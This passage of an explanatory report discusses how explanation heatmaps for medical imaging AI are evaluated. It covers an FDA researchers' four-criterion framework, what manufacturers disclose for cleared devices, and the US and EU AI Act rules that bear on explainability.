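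An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Each doctor would read X-rays with a prediction and either two maps that agree or two that conflict, and the researchers would compare the doctors' accuracy between the two conditions, separately for right and wrong predictions. The experiment would need roughly 1,250 readings per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference from a baseline of 73%. It might need somewhat more because readings by the same doctor tend to be alike. Kayser and colleagues collected 1,700 per condition, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

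### A proposed set of checks

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a manufacturer could test an explanation before doctors use it. All four researchers work at the FDA, but the published version (2026) states that it does not represent the agency's policy. The paper proposes four criteria, to be applied in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor compares |
|---|---|
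| Consistency | Maps before and after small changes to the image |
| Plausibility | The map and experts' markings |
| Fidelity | The map and what the model relies on |
| Usefulness | Doctors' performance with and without the explanation |

The first three need only existing images, so researchers can use them to rule out poor methods before paying for a study with doctors. To test fidelity, Lago and colleagues suggest randomising the network's weights, explaining a model whose workings are known, or deleting features individually or in sequence. Testing usefulness always requires medical professionals, who might do the same task with and without the explanation while researchers record their accuracy and speed.

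Their consistency is the input stability described in earlier sections. A test of it on LIME would need to account for sampling error, which also changes the map.

The criteria require a method to pass plausibility before anyone tests its fidelity, which is a problem when the classifier is flawed. Lago and colleagues write that a map which fails plausibility may lack insight whatever its connection to the model, but they also describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image. A faithful map of that classifier would be implausible, so a strict assessor would reject the method at the second step even though it had correctly exposed the flaw. Testing fidelity first would avoid this, and assessors could then treat a low plausibility score as a warning about the classifier.

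Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, but not on LIME or SHAP. The model was a lesion detector for mammograms. They used synthetic images because they could know each lesion's exact position and vary the X-ray dose without exposing a patient. Half of the 150 images contained one lesion. Both methods' maps changed noticeably with dose and rotation while the model's accuracy stayed stable. In one example, they rotated the image by 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move.

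Ablation-CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity, but one of the fidelity examples is debatable. The researchers removed the most strongly highlighted area of an image and ran the model again. The prediction stayed the same and the heatmap changed a lot, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. In a deletion test, the unchanged prediction would be evidence against the map, since the model apparently didn't need the highlighted area. The lesion detector may also have found the same information elsewhere in the image.

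*Evaluating Explainability* sets no pass thresholds in its framework, leaving them to be justified for each task and type of image. This is reasonable, since more variation is acceptable in a map used to check a classifier during development than in one shown to a surgeon. But it also means that a manufacturer could report all four results and still pass a poor method by choosing lenient thresholds.

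*Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* summarises a 2026 proposal in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* with similar aims. The aims are technical robustness and explanations that are adapted to their users and match the clinical task.

### What cleared devices disclose

Radiology accounts for 77% of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA has cleared, according to *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI*. For most of them, the main public document is the manufacturer's summary. US regulations require this summary to cover the device's intended use, how the device works and the tests that support clearance, but not how the software makes a heatmap or how much that heatmap varies.

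A hospital may therefore be unable to tell from the summary whether a coloured overlay comes from Grad-CAM, SHAP or a network trained to outline lesions. The difference matters because a trained detector's outline predicts where the disease is, and a hospital can check that prediction against radiologists' markings. Those markings can't confirm a LIME or SHAP map, because the map describes the classifier.

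Lago and colleagues' proposed scorecard would fill much of this gap. It lists the explanation method, the software and version, the intended users and task, known failures, and the results on the four criteria. This would also meet Elangovan and Ting's proposal that approvals name the explanation method. For LIME, a useful scorecard would also list the segmentation, fill, distance, kernel width and number of masks.

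### US and EU rules

No FDA rule requires LIME, SHAP or a test of whether their maps are stable. A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding a LIME map to a chest X-ray classifier would not exempt it from this regulation.

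In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices describe the model, its data and its performance to the agency and to users. FDA guidance is not legally binding. Principles that the agency published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 also call for clear information about a device, including its logic "when available", which allows for the possibility that a manufacturer cannot explain the logic.

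According to the University of Michigan, the FDA wants models to be transparent enough for clinicians to review their reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that review as a safeguard.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers explanations in more detail. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. This covers most software that helps to diagnose disease from scans. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to explain its output.

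Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but doesn't name any. Article 15 requires the AI system as a whole to be accurate and robust, but sets no test of whether repeated explanations agree. A manufacturer could probably comply without heatmaps by providing clear instructions, performance figures and user training. A manufacturer that builds LIME into its product and advertises it as a way to check diagnoses may still need evidence that LIME works for that purpose, because EU device law forbids misleading claims about what a device does.

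The original timetable applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028. None of the Act's articles mentions LIME, SHAP or a stability test, so the choice of date doesn't affect whether the Act requires them.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage but not the ordinary reading of scans. Where it applies, the hospital must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A coloured patch on an X-ray would not be enough unless a doctor also explained what it meant and how much weight it had.
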